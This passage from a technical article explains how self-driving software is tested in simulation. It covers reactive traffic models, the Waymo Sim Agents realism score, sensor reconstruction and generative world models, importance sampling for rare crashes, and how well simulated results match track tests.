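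Records of fatal crashes also leave out dangerous situations that human drivers handled safely, including any that the software would handle badly. The percentages therefore do not show how much the software would reduce road deaths, and Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the study as a comprehensive estimate of the software's effect on safety.

The responder results are more informative, though they come from only 39 simulations. If these were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the software could avoid might be between about 67% and 91%. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software needed no emergency braking or steering, so small errors in the reconstruction probably wouldn't change the outcome. But it only narrowly avoided some of the crashes at intersections, where a slightly different speed or position could have caused a collision.

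The original drivers are also an easy standard to beat, since some may have been distracted, drunk or speeding. Waymo's researchers later re-examined fatal crashes in Chandler against a stricter standard, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger.

Some of the 2021 study's assumptions made the test harder than reality. For example, the other driver never braked or swerved, even if the real one had. Other assumptions made the test easier. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, and the simulation left out most of the surrounding traffic because the crash records rarely described it. This meant that no passing lorry could hide the other car until it was too late to brake.

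## Supplying what the recording lacks: road users that react and new sensor data

Once a simulated car leaves the recorded path, the log no longer shows how other people would have responded or what the car's sensors would have measured from its new position. Developers use traffic models to simulate the responses and sensor simulators to generate the measurements.

### Traffic that follows a rule

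The simplest traffic models are formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which the physicists Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000, calculates how a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle:

a = a_max × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v∆v / (2√(a_max × b))

The driver's speed is v, and v₀ is the speed they would choose on an empty road. The gap to the vehicle ahead is s, and ∆v is how fast it is closing. The desired gap, s*, is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a time T, and an extra allowance when the car is catching up. The driver's normal maximum acceleration is a_max, and b is a comfortable braking rate.

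In the earlier replay example, the recorded car behind ran into the simulated car because it could not react. After three seconds the gap was 7.75 metres and closing at 1.5 metres per second. Suppose the IDM controls the following car from that moment, starting at 10 metres per second, with v₀ = 15 metres per second, s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1 second, a_max = 1.5 metres per second squared and b = 2 metres per second squared. The desired gap is then 2 + 10 + 4.3 = 16.3 metres. The acceleration is 1.5 × (1 − 0.20 − 4.44), or about −5.5 metres per second squared, so the car brakes hard and the false crash no longer occurs.

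The simulated car brakes far harder than necessary, though. If the car ahead keeps its speed, slowing at 0.15 metres per second squared would be enough to avoid touching it. The formula makes the car brake hard to restore the desired gap, whereas a person might ease off and let the gap recover over several seconds. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call IDM traffic "overly accommodating" and replayed traffic much too aggressive. Tests with overly aggressive traffic produce false alarms, and tests with overly accommodating traffic let unsafe software pass. If new software cuts in too closely, for example, the simulated drivers behind it will brake in time more often than real ones would.

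The IDM also models only how a vehicle follows the one ahead. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists a simulator that pairs it with a second rule, MOBIL, for changing lanes. Neither rule models when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

### Traffic models trained on logs

Other traffic models learn from recordings. The Chinese company Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, describes one in *Apollo World* (2026). Its researchers cut recorded movements into short segments and chose 2,048 typical ones for each kind of road user. The model receives the road layout and each road user's recent movements and destination. It gives every segment a probability of coming next, much as a language model does with words.

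During training, the penalty for each prediction is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the segment that the person followed. The penalty is 1.6 when p is 0.2 but only 0.22 when p is 0.8, so training raises the probability the model gives to what people did. Baidu used about 712 million frames of ordinary driving and 504 million that contained interactions such as merging.

A model trained only to continue recordings makes small errors, which in a closed loop soon take the simulated traffic into positions that few human drivers were ever in. Baidu therefore added a second and a third stage of training. In the second, the model runs on its own output for several steps and researchers compare the result with the recording. In the third, the model receives penalties for collisions, for crossing hard barriers and, less heavily, for straying from the recorded path.

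| After training stage | Average position error over four seconds | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuing recordings | 0.79 m | 1.60% |
| 2. Running on its own output | 0.74 m | 1.51% |
| 3. Penalties for collisions | 0.78 m | 0.60% |

The third stage cut collisions by 60%, but the simulated traffic matched the recordings slightly less well.

Baidu then tested its robotaxi software in this traffic. In ordinary scenes, 92.3% of simulations with replayed traffic ended without a collision, compared with 98.9% when the traffic could react. In a second set of scenes, where every replay ended in a collision, reactive traffic prevented 93.7% of the collisions. Many of the prevented collisions were probably false alarms. In others, the software may have made a real mistake that the simulated drivers accommodated. The figures don't separate the two.

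Engineers can also make Baidu's simulated drivers more cautious or more assertive. In crowded scenes, the rate of collisions with the test car was 2.1% at the most cautious setting, 3.8% by default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. Engineers can compare two releases fairly by using the same setting for both. But to estimate a crash rate, they need to know which setting matches real drivers.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

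The best-known measure of how realistic simulated traffic is is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began as a competition in 2023. Each model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start.

The recording contains only one of the many things that could have happened next, so the challenge measures how likely the simulations make it:

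1. A program measures features of each road user's movement, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, and whether it collides or leaves the road. The 2025 version added running red lights, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*.
2. For each feature, the program sorts the values from the 32 simulations into bins.
3. It finds the bin that contains the recorded value at each moment and notes what share of the simulated values fell there.
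4. It averages these shares over time with a geometric mean, and then takes a weighted average over all the features and scenes.

For example, if 20% of the simulated speeds fall in the right bin at one moment and 5% at another, the speed score for those two moments is √(0.2 × 0.05) = 0.1. A model that always predicts the same future scores badly whenever that future is wrong, so the score rewards variety. Montali and colleagues found that one model scored 11% higher with 32 varied simulations than with 32 identical ones.

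The highest possible score is below 1 because the program pools each road user's simulated values over all eight seconds, so even a perfect copy of a drive has speeds in several bins. Copying the recording into all 32 simulations scored 0.722 in 2023. Waymo has since changed the features and their weights, so current scores can't be compared with that figure.

Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, compared the leading models on the 2025 version of the score:

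| Model | Realism score |
|---|---|
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 |
| SMART-tiny CAT-K | 0.7856 |

All three predict movement one segment at a time, as Baidu's model does. RLFTSim also uses the challenge's score as its training reward. For comparison, SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the challenge, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

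The top three are only 0.0011 apart, and scores like these have a standard error of about 0.0003, so their order means little. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that progress may have levelled off partly because of weaknesses in the score.

### Why a realistic average can hide bad reactions

Rare conflicts barely affect a traffic model's average score, even though they may be the scenes the developer most needs to simulate. Suppose that in one scene out of 10,000 a driver runs a red light into the test car's path. A model in which no driver ever does this might score zero on that scene, but its overall score would fall by less than 0.0001, which is well within the standard error.

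Montali and colleagues point out that the recordings behind the challenge contain few such events. Some contestants also designed their models to discard simulated futures with collisions. This removes the distracted drivers found on real roads. It can also remove crashes that the test car itself caused, which makes the car look safer than it is.

The challenge also allows the contestant's traffic model to drive the test car. In practice, the developer's software drives it and may do something the traffic model did not predict. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 2,636 scenes in which the car departs from the recording, for instance by changing lanes or stopping. In the chosen scenes, the other road users would have to react but could reasonably avoid a crash. The table shows how many road users per 100 scenes were at fault in a collision with the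 test car.

| Traffic model | Traffic model also drives the test car | Test car departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| CAT-K | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| TrajTok | 1.0 | 14.1 |

These models are still far better than replay, which produced 98 such collisions per 100 scenes. But about one collision for every seven scenes is a lot of false alarms, even if the researchers deliberately chose difficult scenes.

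A model that matches recordings better does not always react better. An older model called MTR strayed further from the recorded paths than another called CTG (2.5 metres on average against 1.9), but it had less than a quarter as many at-fault collisions when the test car departed from the recording. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score had a worse collision rate than competing models.

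Updating a model's plans less often can improve its score while making simulated drivers' reactions worse. In the 2023 results, a model scored 0.338 when it updated its plans ten times a second and 0.575 when it updated them twice a second. Fewer updates give errors fewer chances to build up. But simulated drivers need frequent updates to respond to a car that the model doesn't control, and Zhang and colleagues found that more frequent updates generally reduced collisions.

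The challenge also scores collisions crudely, counting only whether a road user collided during a simulation, not how often or how badly. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse added artificial collisions to copies of recorded drives. One collision in each of the 32 simulations lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every moment of a single simulation hardly changed it.

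Errors in the recordings cause a further problem. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road, and attributed these events mainly to labelling errors. A simulated driver that copied the recordings exactly, but without those events, scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) suggests also counting abnormal events among all the moving road users in a scene, because the challenge scores only some of them. Separate counts for cut-ins, junctions and pedestrians would be more useful to a developer than one average, since a traffic model may be good enough for one kind of test but not another.

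### Rebuilding a scene from a log

Traffic models produce positions and movements, which are enough to test planning software. But Kodiak's late detection of a vehicle pulling over was a perception fault, and reproducing such a fault from a new position requires new camera images and lidar measurements. End-to-end networks need this sensor data in every test because they take it directly as input.

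One way to produce the data is to rebuild the recorded scene in three dimensions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniSim*, describe a system from the Canadian self-driving company Waabi that does this from a single drive:

1. The program separates the fixed background from the moving road users, and represents each road user with a box and a path.
2. It combines the lidar measurements of the background from the whole drive to find the solid surfaces. Near those surfaces it sets up a fine grid, whose cells hold numbers that describe shape and appearance.
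3. Each moving road user gets its own grid. A neural network that has learned what road users have in common fills in the sides that the sensors never recorded. For vehicles, the program also assumes that the left and right sides match.
4. To draw an image, the program follows imaginary rays from the camera into the scene and combines the numbers along each ray. A second network turns the result into a picture.
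5. The program compares its images and lidar measurements with the real ones, adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times.

In the fourth step, each point along a ray contributes according to its own opacity and how much the points in front of it let through:

wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where αᵢ is the opacity of point i, from 0 to 1. Suppose a ray passes through the edge of a hedge ten metres away, with an opacity of 0.3, and then meets a solid wall at 20 metres. The hedge contributes 30% of the result and the wall 70%.

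For lidar, the program averages distances using the same weights. In this example it would report 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 metres, a point in empty air between the hedge and the wall. Yang and colleagues reduce such errors by training the weights to concentrate around the surface that the real lidar measured.

Gaussian splatting is a newer way to do the same job. It replaces the grid with a very large number of soft-edged ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, direction, opacity and colour. The program adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. To draw a new view, it projects the ellipsoids onto the image and blends them from front to back, which is usually faster than following rays through a grid. *Apollo World* uses this method for streets that Baidu's cars have recorded.

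Both methods represent each road user separately from the background, so engineers can edit the scene. In UniSim, they move a vehicle by changing the position and direction of its box, and remove it by leaving out its grid. The program then fills in any background that the vehicle hid throughout the recording. Engineers can also insert a vehicle from another log. In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues took a white saloon that had turned left and made it swerve back into the test car's lane.

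The driving software can then drive through the edited scene in a closed loop, and the program draws new sensor data after each decision.

### How closely the rebuilt data match real data

Yang and colleagues measured the difference between real and simulated images using an object detector trained on real images. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed objects and false detections. The images came from recorded drives in San Francisco.

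| Images | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Real | 40.9 |
| Simulated, from the recorded position | 40.2 |
| Simulated, from two metres to one side | 37.0 |

From the recorded position, the simulated images were almost as good as real ones for this purpose. Moving the car two metres sideways lowered the score by a further 3.2 points. Some of that drop may have come from a harder view rather than worse images, and there were no real images from the shifted position to check this against. But a separate measure of image realism also got worse between two and three metres. AETHER reports similar limits of two and three metres for its driving models, which is less than the car moves sideways in a full lane change.

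The simulated lidar data was also close to the real data. Half of the simulated distances were within ten centimetres of the real ones, and 99.6% of real lidar points had a simulated counterpart.

However, similar detection scores don't guarantee similar driving. Yang and colleagues also ran a complete driving system on real and simulated images of the same drives. By their measure of consistency, the positions it planned for five seconds ahead differed by about six metres between the two, even though the simulated car had not left its recorded path. The detector may do equally well on average but miss different objects or place them slightly differently, so the planner chooses a different speed or path.

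UniSim could not change the lighting or weather, or model the moving limbs of pedestrians, which matter because a turning body can show that somebody is about to step into the road. No reconstruction can recover what was behind a parked van if no sensor recorded it.

### Generative world models

A generative world model can generate sensor data for scenes that no car has recorded. Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data for its own sensors along with camera images. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

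Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- Through driving actions, they can send the car along a different path, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it originally gave way.
- Through the scene layout, they can change the roads, the traffic lights and what other road users do.
- Through written instructions, they can change the weather or time of day, or create a whole new scene.

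The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Waymo says this gives the "highest degree of realism and factuality", since it starts from real footage. But a dashcam records only video, so the model has to infer all of the lidar data.

Waymo says that Gaussian splatting breaks down when the simulated route is too different from the recorded one, whereas Waymo's own model stays realistic and consistent. UniSim's lower score after a two-metre shift supports the claim about Gaussian splatting. The claim about Waymo's model is also reasonable, because a model that has learned from many streets can generate a plausible side for a building that the cameras recorded only from the front.

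But Waymo's evidence consists of demonstrations it chose itself. It published no figures for how far the car can depart from the recorded route, or how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar. It also did not report whether its perception software detects the same objects in real and generated versions of a scene, the test Yang and colleagues ran on UniSim.

Baidu published measurements for Apollo World, which generates images for ten cameras and data for four lidars. It starts with random noise and removes it in four steps, guided by the road layout, the positions of road users, a written description and the previous images. Baidu tested it on 200 scenes kept out of training. The generated and real lidar data were 0.33 metres apart by Chamfer distance, a measure based on how far each lidar point is from the nearest point in the other set. A slower version with 35 steps reached 0.28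 metres.

These tests compared generated data with real recordings of the same drives, so they give engineers an idea of the error to expect when the generator recreates a recorded drive. They don't establish how accurate it is on a different route, which is a harder case.

### When a plausible scene is wrong

The main objection to generative simulators is that a scene can look convincing and still be wrong. A generated wet road might look right to a person even though the simulated lidar returns from it are stronger than a real sensor would measure. The software would then detect the kerb more easily than on a real wet road, and would pass a test it should have failed.

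Baidu's results show that realism and accuracy can conflict. The team trained a generator to repair flawed images from its Gaussian reconstructions, then added a training term that rewards realistic texture. The images' overall statistics moved closer to those of real images, with the difference falling from 28.0 to 24.7 on a standard scale. But the images matched the recordings less closely pixel by pixel, and their signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 28.3 to 27.7 decibels. The drop is small, and many pixel errors don't matter for driving, but a developer who judged the images only by realism would have missed it.

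Asking experts to judge the results has the same weakness. In *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 people with experience in autonomous driving compared a new generative simulator with four others and preferred it in 72% to 98% of scenarios. The simulator's training also included rewards from an AI model that judged whether scenes were physically plausible. Experts can spot a car passing through a barrier, but they are much less likely to know whether a real camera would have shown a distant cyclist clearly enough for the software to detect.

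The seriousness of the objection depends on how engineers use the result. Plausible scenes are good enough for finding possible faults. If the car fails to slow down for a generated elephant, engineers can look for the cause, and if the problem is in the image, they have lost only some time. A pass is useful evidence of safety only if the generated sensor data are at least as difficult for the car as real data. To estimate a crash rate, engineers also need the simulated events to happen as often as they do on the road, and they can't learn how often cars meet elephants by generating one.

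Developers could partly test Waymo's claim about unrecorded routes by having two cars record the same street at the same time from different lanes. Engineers would generate the second car's view from the first car's log, run the perception software on both the generated and real views, and compare what it detects. This would test the claim on ordinary streets, but not in extreme conditions such as a tornado.

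## Concentrating simulated driving on rare dangerous events

If simulated traffic behaves exactly like real traffic, crashes are as rare in the simulator as on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a simulated car in realistic highway traffic. It crashed about once in every 6.3 million drives of 400 metres. Measuring that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives.

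Adding computers helps only up to a point. For drives of 25 kilometres, reaching the same precision takes 1.7 million drives. If each drive lasts 15 minutes and 1,000 machines share the work, the test takes nearly 18 days, and engineers have to repeat it for every release.

### How importance sampling works

Engineers can shorten the test with importance sampling, which means making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then counting each resulting crash for less. Suppose real drivers run a red light once in 10,000 junction crossings, and the simulator raises this to once in ten. Red-light running is then 1,000 times too common, so engineers count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. They count a crash in any other run as 1.11 crashes, because those runs are now slightly too rare.

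The general rule is

E_p[f(X)] = E_q[f(X) × p(X) / q(X)]

where X is everything that the other road users do in one simulated drive. Its probability is p(X) in ordinary traffic and q(X) in the altered traffic. The value of f(X) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of f under p is the crash rate in ordinary traffic. The ratio p/q is called the weight. The two sides are equal because averaging under q multiplies each term by q(X), which cancels the q(X) in the weight. The altered traffic must still allow every behaviour that could cause a crash in ordinary traffic, since engineers cannot give a weight to a crash that never happens.

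Suppose an event occurs once in a million drives, and engineers want to estimate its rate with a standard error of 10%. They need about 100 events, because the error in a count is roughly its square root. In ordinary traffic, that takes about 100 million drives. If the altered traffic produces the event once in 100 drives, and the events all have weights close to 1/10,000, about 10,000 drives are enough.

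Unequal weights reduce the saving. Suppose 99 of the 100 events have a weight of 1/20,000 and the last has a weight of 1/200. The estimate is still about one in a million, but half of it comes from a single event that could easily have happened twice or not at all, so the standard error is about 50% of the estimate. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance.

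### Training simulated drivers to be dangerous

Keeping the weights similar from one drive to the next is difficult in traffic, because small changes to many decisions can multiply into large differences. Each simulated driver makes a new decision every tenth of a second, and the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If the simulator made each of 100 decisions 10% more likely than in ordinary traffic, the weight would be about 1/14,000.

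In Feng and colleagues' method, a formula picks the vehicle and manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, that pose the greatest risk of a crash within about a second at each dangerous moment. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%. The other vehicles drive as usual, and their decisions don't affect the weight.

The network learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Whenever a training drive ended in a crash, the network received a penalty that grew with the crash's weight. A large weight means the altered traffic produces that crash too rarely, so the network could reduce the penalty by making the crash more common. But it could also reduce the penalty by never producing some kinds of crash. When the researchers let the network generate its own training drives, the estimated crash rate came out too low. They solved this by generating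 the drives with a fixed 1% probability of the dangerous manoeuvre.

Most moments in traffic are useless for this training because nothing another driver might do would noticeably change the risk. The researchers removed those moments, which made up 99.8% of the total in the two-lane highway simulation, and called the method dense reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment that kept every moment, the network failed to learn to cause crashes.

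The researchers then tried the method with a real car, a Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving system Autoware. It drove on a four-kilometre highway loop and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track. In these vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the car received the positions of virtual vehicles by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. Its steering and braking were real, but the tests bypassed its perception software.

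The table shows how many tests were needed to measure the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
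| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

With trained traffic, the 18-day test of 25-kilometre drives would take half an hour. A 30% margin of error is small enough to detect a doubling of the crash rate in a new release, but not a 20% increase.

Feng and colleagues describe the method as 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, but the higher figure comes from the track tests, which used a simplified traffic model. With the realistic model, they would have needed about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The simulations are therefore a better guide to the speedup in realistic traffic.

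The two-lane result shows how much unequal weights can reduce the benefit of making crashes more common. The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100. It needed about 290 crashes, while about 30 would have been enough if their weights had been equal.

To check the method's accuracy, the researchers also ran 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. The weighted results agreed with these for every type of crash, within the margin of error, but the ordinary drives contained only about 37 crashes, too few to compare each type precisely. The same trained traffic also worked with a second simulated driving system, again reducing the number of tests needed by a factor of about 1,000. Developers who release software often may therefore not have to retrain the traffic for each release.

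### Adding human error to the traffic

Recorded driving contains few crashes, so in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their simulated drivers prone to human errors. At each step, a driver has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest road users. They based the errors on American crash investigations, which attribute about 41% of crashes to drivers not noticing something and 33% to bad decisions. They then ran the simulation repeatedly, adjusting the probability of each error until the mix of crashes resembled real crash records.

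*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human drivers in the simulated version of Mcity had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had tuned the model to crash records, so the match is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be. They also had no real data for checking the model's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

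They used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, again without testing its perception. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found specific faults. In one, which Autoware's developers have since fixed, the car changed its path to avoid a vehicle entering a small roundabout and then got stuck.

Importance sampling is hardly necessary for software this unsafe, which would crash 100 times in about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic. A car as safe as a human driver would have to drive 33 million miles to crash that many times. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the method measures the low crash rates of a car nearly ready for release.

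The result also differs greatly from that of the 2023 track test. The 21 million ordinary tests needed at Mcity imply about one crash in 700,000 tests. Even if each test covered only half a mile, the crash rate per mile would be about 1,000 times lower than in the 2026 result, and roughly as low as a human driver's. The two studies used different versions of Autoware and different traffic, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from the traffic.

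### Searching for failures without measuring a rate

Engineers can also alter a simulation just to find failures, which is called adversarial testing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a separate task from estimating how often a system fails. Engineers can stop a search at the first failure, but to estimate the failure rate they have to account for all the ways the system can fail and how likely each one is.

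One common method, adaptive stress testing, trains a program to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. The program loses points for choosing unlikely events and for failing to cause a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the method to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends it to cars.

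Warner, Eddy and colleagues worked with engineers from Torc to search for failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs when adaptive stress testing chose the errors. A second search method, which uses a diffusion model to generate varied errors, caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs.

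Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash on the road, because the programs chose errors that would cause collisions. The researchers also based the random errors on a limit for acceptable sensor error, not on measurements from a real sensor. Even for that error model, 2,000 runs without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is no higher than about one in 670 runs.

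Counting the failures found by a search can also exaggerate the number of faults. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that such searches tend to converge on a single failure. When Warner and colleagues analysed 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing, they found only three main patterns. The second method found only nine collisions, but they were more varied. Four were physically impossible to avoid by braking, which leaves five for engineers to investigate as planning faults.

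Predefined tests have a similar limitation. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of Liu and colleagues' tests of people crossing away from a crosswalk. But the researchers chose those tests to cover a range of difficulty, so the percentage doesn't measure how often Autoware would hit someone per mile of city driving.

### When the traffic model is wrong

Importance sampling can give a precise but wrong answer, because the weights depend on the model of ordinary traffic. In the red-light example, drivers in that model run a red light once in 10,000 crossings. If real drivers do so once in 1,000, each resulting crash should count as a hundredth of a crash instead of a thousandth. The estimated rate of these crashes is then ten times too low, however many simulations the engineers run.

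Misjudging how often a dangerous event happens can even reverse a comparison between two releases. Suppose the old release has four cut-in crashes and four red-light crashes per million miles, while the new one has two cut-in crashes and ten red-light crashes. The total rises from eight to 12, so the new release is 50% worse. If the model understates red-light running tenfold, the simulated totals are 4.4 for the old release and 3.0 for the new one, which makes the new release look 32% safer.

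Engineers can check how sensitive a result is to p, the assumed probability of red-light running, without running the simulations again. The weight is p/q, so they can change p and recalculate the weights for the same drives. If a plausible change in p reverses the result, they need better data on how often drivers run red lights.

A fleet can collect some of that data quickly on the road, because dangerous behaviour is far more common than crashes. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and encounters a certain kind of dangerous cut-in once every 10,000 miles, it records about 400 a week. These records remain useful after a software change, as long as other drivers don't behave very differently around the new release. Engineers can therefore use importance sampling to combine data on other drivers, collected over many releases, with a quick simulation of the release they want to test.

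Assigning a probability to everything that happens in traffic is much harder. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic testing of autonomous systems rarely has the explicit probability model that importance sampling requires. Even with such a model, the simulator may concentrate on the wrong dangers. Liu and colleagues identify dangerous manoeuvres by estimating whether a human-like driver would crash, but software can fail where a person would not. They cite research finding that more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If the software fails in a situation rated as harmless, the simulator won't make that situation more common, and engineers may wait as long for the crash as they would in ordinary traffic.

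*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated road users. This could add dangerous behaviour that ordinary recordings lack, but like Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes, it misses the driving software's own mistakes.

Importance sampling cannot make an event more common if the traffic model leaves it out, because that event has a probability of zero. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles on roads of different shapes and left changes in the weather to future work. A woman pushing a bicycle across the road, as in Tempe, would never have appeared in their simulation, however many drives they ran.

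## How well simulated results predict real driving

A simulator can omit a hazard, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, or include it but model the tyres, camera or timing inaccurately. Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen real-world properties, so one simulator can have high fidelity for braking and low fidelity for radar. Where fidelity is low, the difference between simulated and real results, called the reality gap, can be large.

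Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. Any of these parts can have its own gap between simulation and reality.

| Part | What it covers | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road, weather and light | A simulated hill is flatter than the real one |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | Simulated drivers always brake in time |
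| Perception | The sensors and the data they supply | The simulated lidar returns too few points |
| Localisation | The estimate of the car's own position | The simulated position has no GPS error |
| Actuation | Steering, throttle, brakes and the car's motion | The simulated tyres grip too well in the wet |
| Control hardware | The onboard computer and the driving software on it | The software runs faster on a server than in the car |

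A difference between simulation and reality matters to a test only if it changes whether the car passes. Suppose the real brakes respond a twentieth of a second later than the simulated ones. At 30 miles an hour, the real car travels another 67 centimetres before it stops. It would still stop in time if the simulated car stopped five metres short of a pedestrian, but would hit her if the simulated car stopped only half a metre short. A much more noticeable flaw, such as a sky of the wrong colour, may not affect the result.

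### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications since 2018 and found 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap in driving tests. In 179 of them, researchers tried to narrow the gap. The most studied areas were scenarios and road users (109 studies) and perception (105), while only seven studies dealt with localisation.

The researchers sorted the measures into four groups: sensor data and perception, the software's driving behaviour, the vehicle's physical motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used measures from more than one group. Nine of these used measures from at least three groups, including three studies that covered all four. Sensor and perception measures appeared in 107 studies, while safety outcomes appeared in only 34.

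An error in the sensor data can change a test's verdict only by changing how the software behaves. A study that measures only image quality therefore cannot show whether better images make the test more accurate. Measuring collisions as well is not enough, because the two may change for separate reasons. To establish the link, researchers would have to alter one thing at a time, for instance by adding realistic noise to the simulated camera, and record whether the car brakes later and whether it then fails the test. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell from their data how many of the 61 studies did this.

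Their survey therefore describes what researchers have measured, but it cannot establish how often simulators give correct results or which gaps most often make them wrong. It also leaves out industrial reports, so it would miss comparisons that developers make privately. Outsiders would struggle to recheck much of the published work because 188 of the studies reported no public code, data or other materials.

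### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct way to check how well simulation predicts real driving is to run the same test in both and compare the results. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a Lincoln saloon running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated the car turning right as a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they paused. They counted a test as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulations.

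The researchers then ran seven of these tests on a test track. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been comfortably safe. They ran each one several times, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
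| Safe (5 tests) | 15 | 1 | 14 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing which tests to run, since the tests it marked as unsafe went wrong far more often than the others. A simulated pass is much weaker evidence that the car is safe. One unsafe run in 15 is consistent with a false-pass rate from almost zero to about 32%, and the true uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of the same test aren't independent.

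The simulated distances matched the track results less well than the verdicts did. In one test, the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian, but in one track run it came within 1.94 metres. In another, the minimum distance was 4.78 metres in simulation and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs. When track results vary that much, a single simulated result cannot match them all, so a better simulator would predict how often the car fails.

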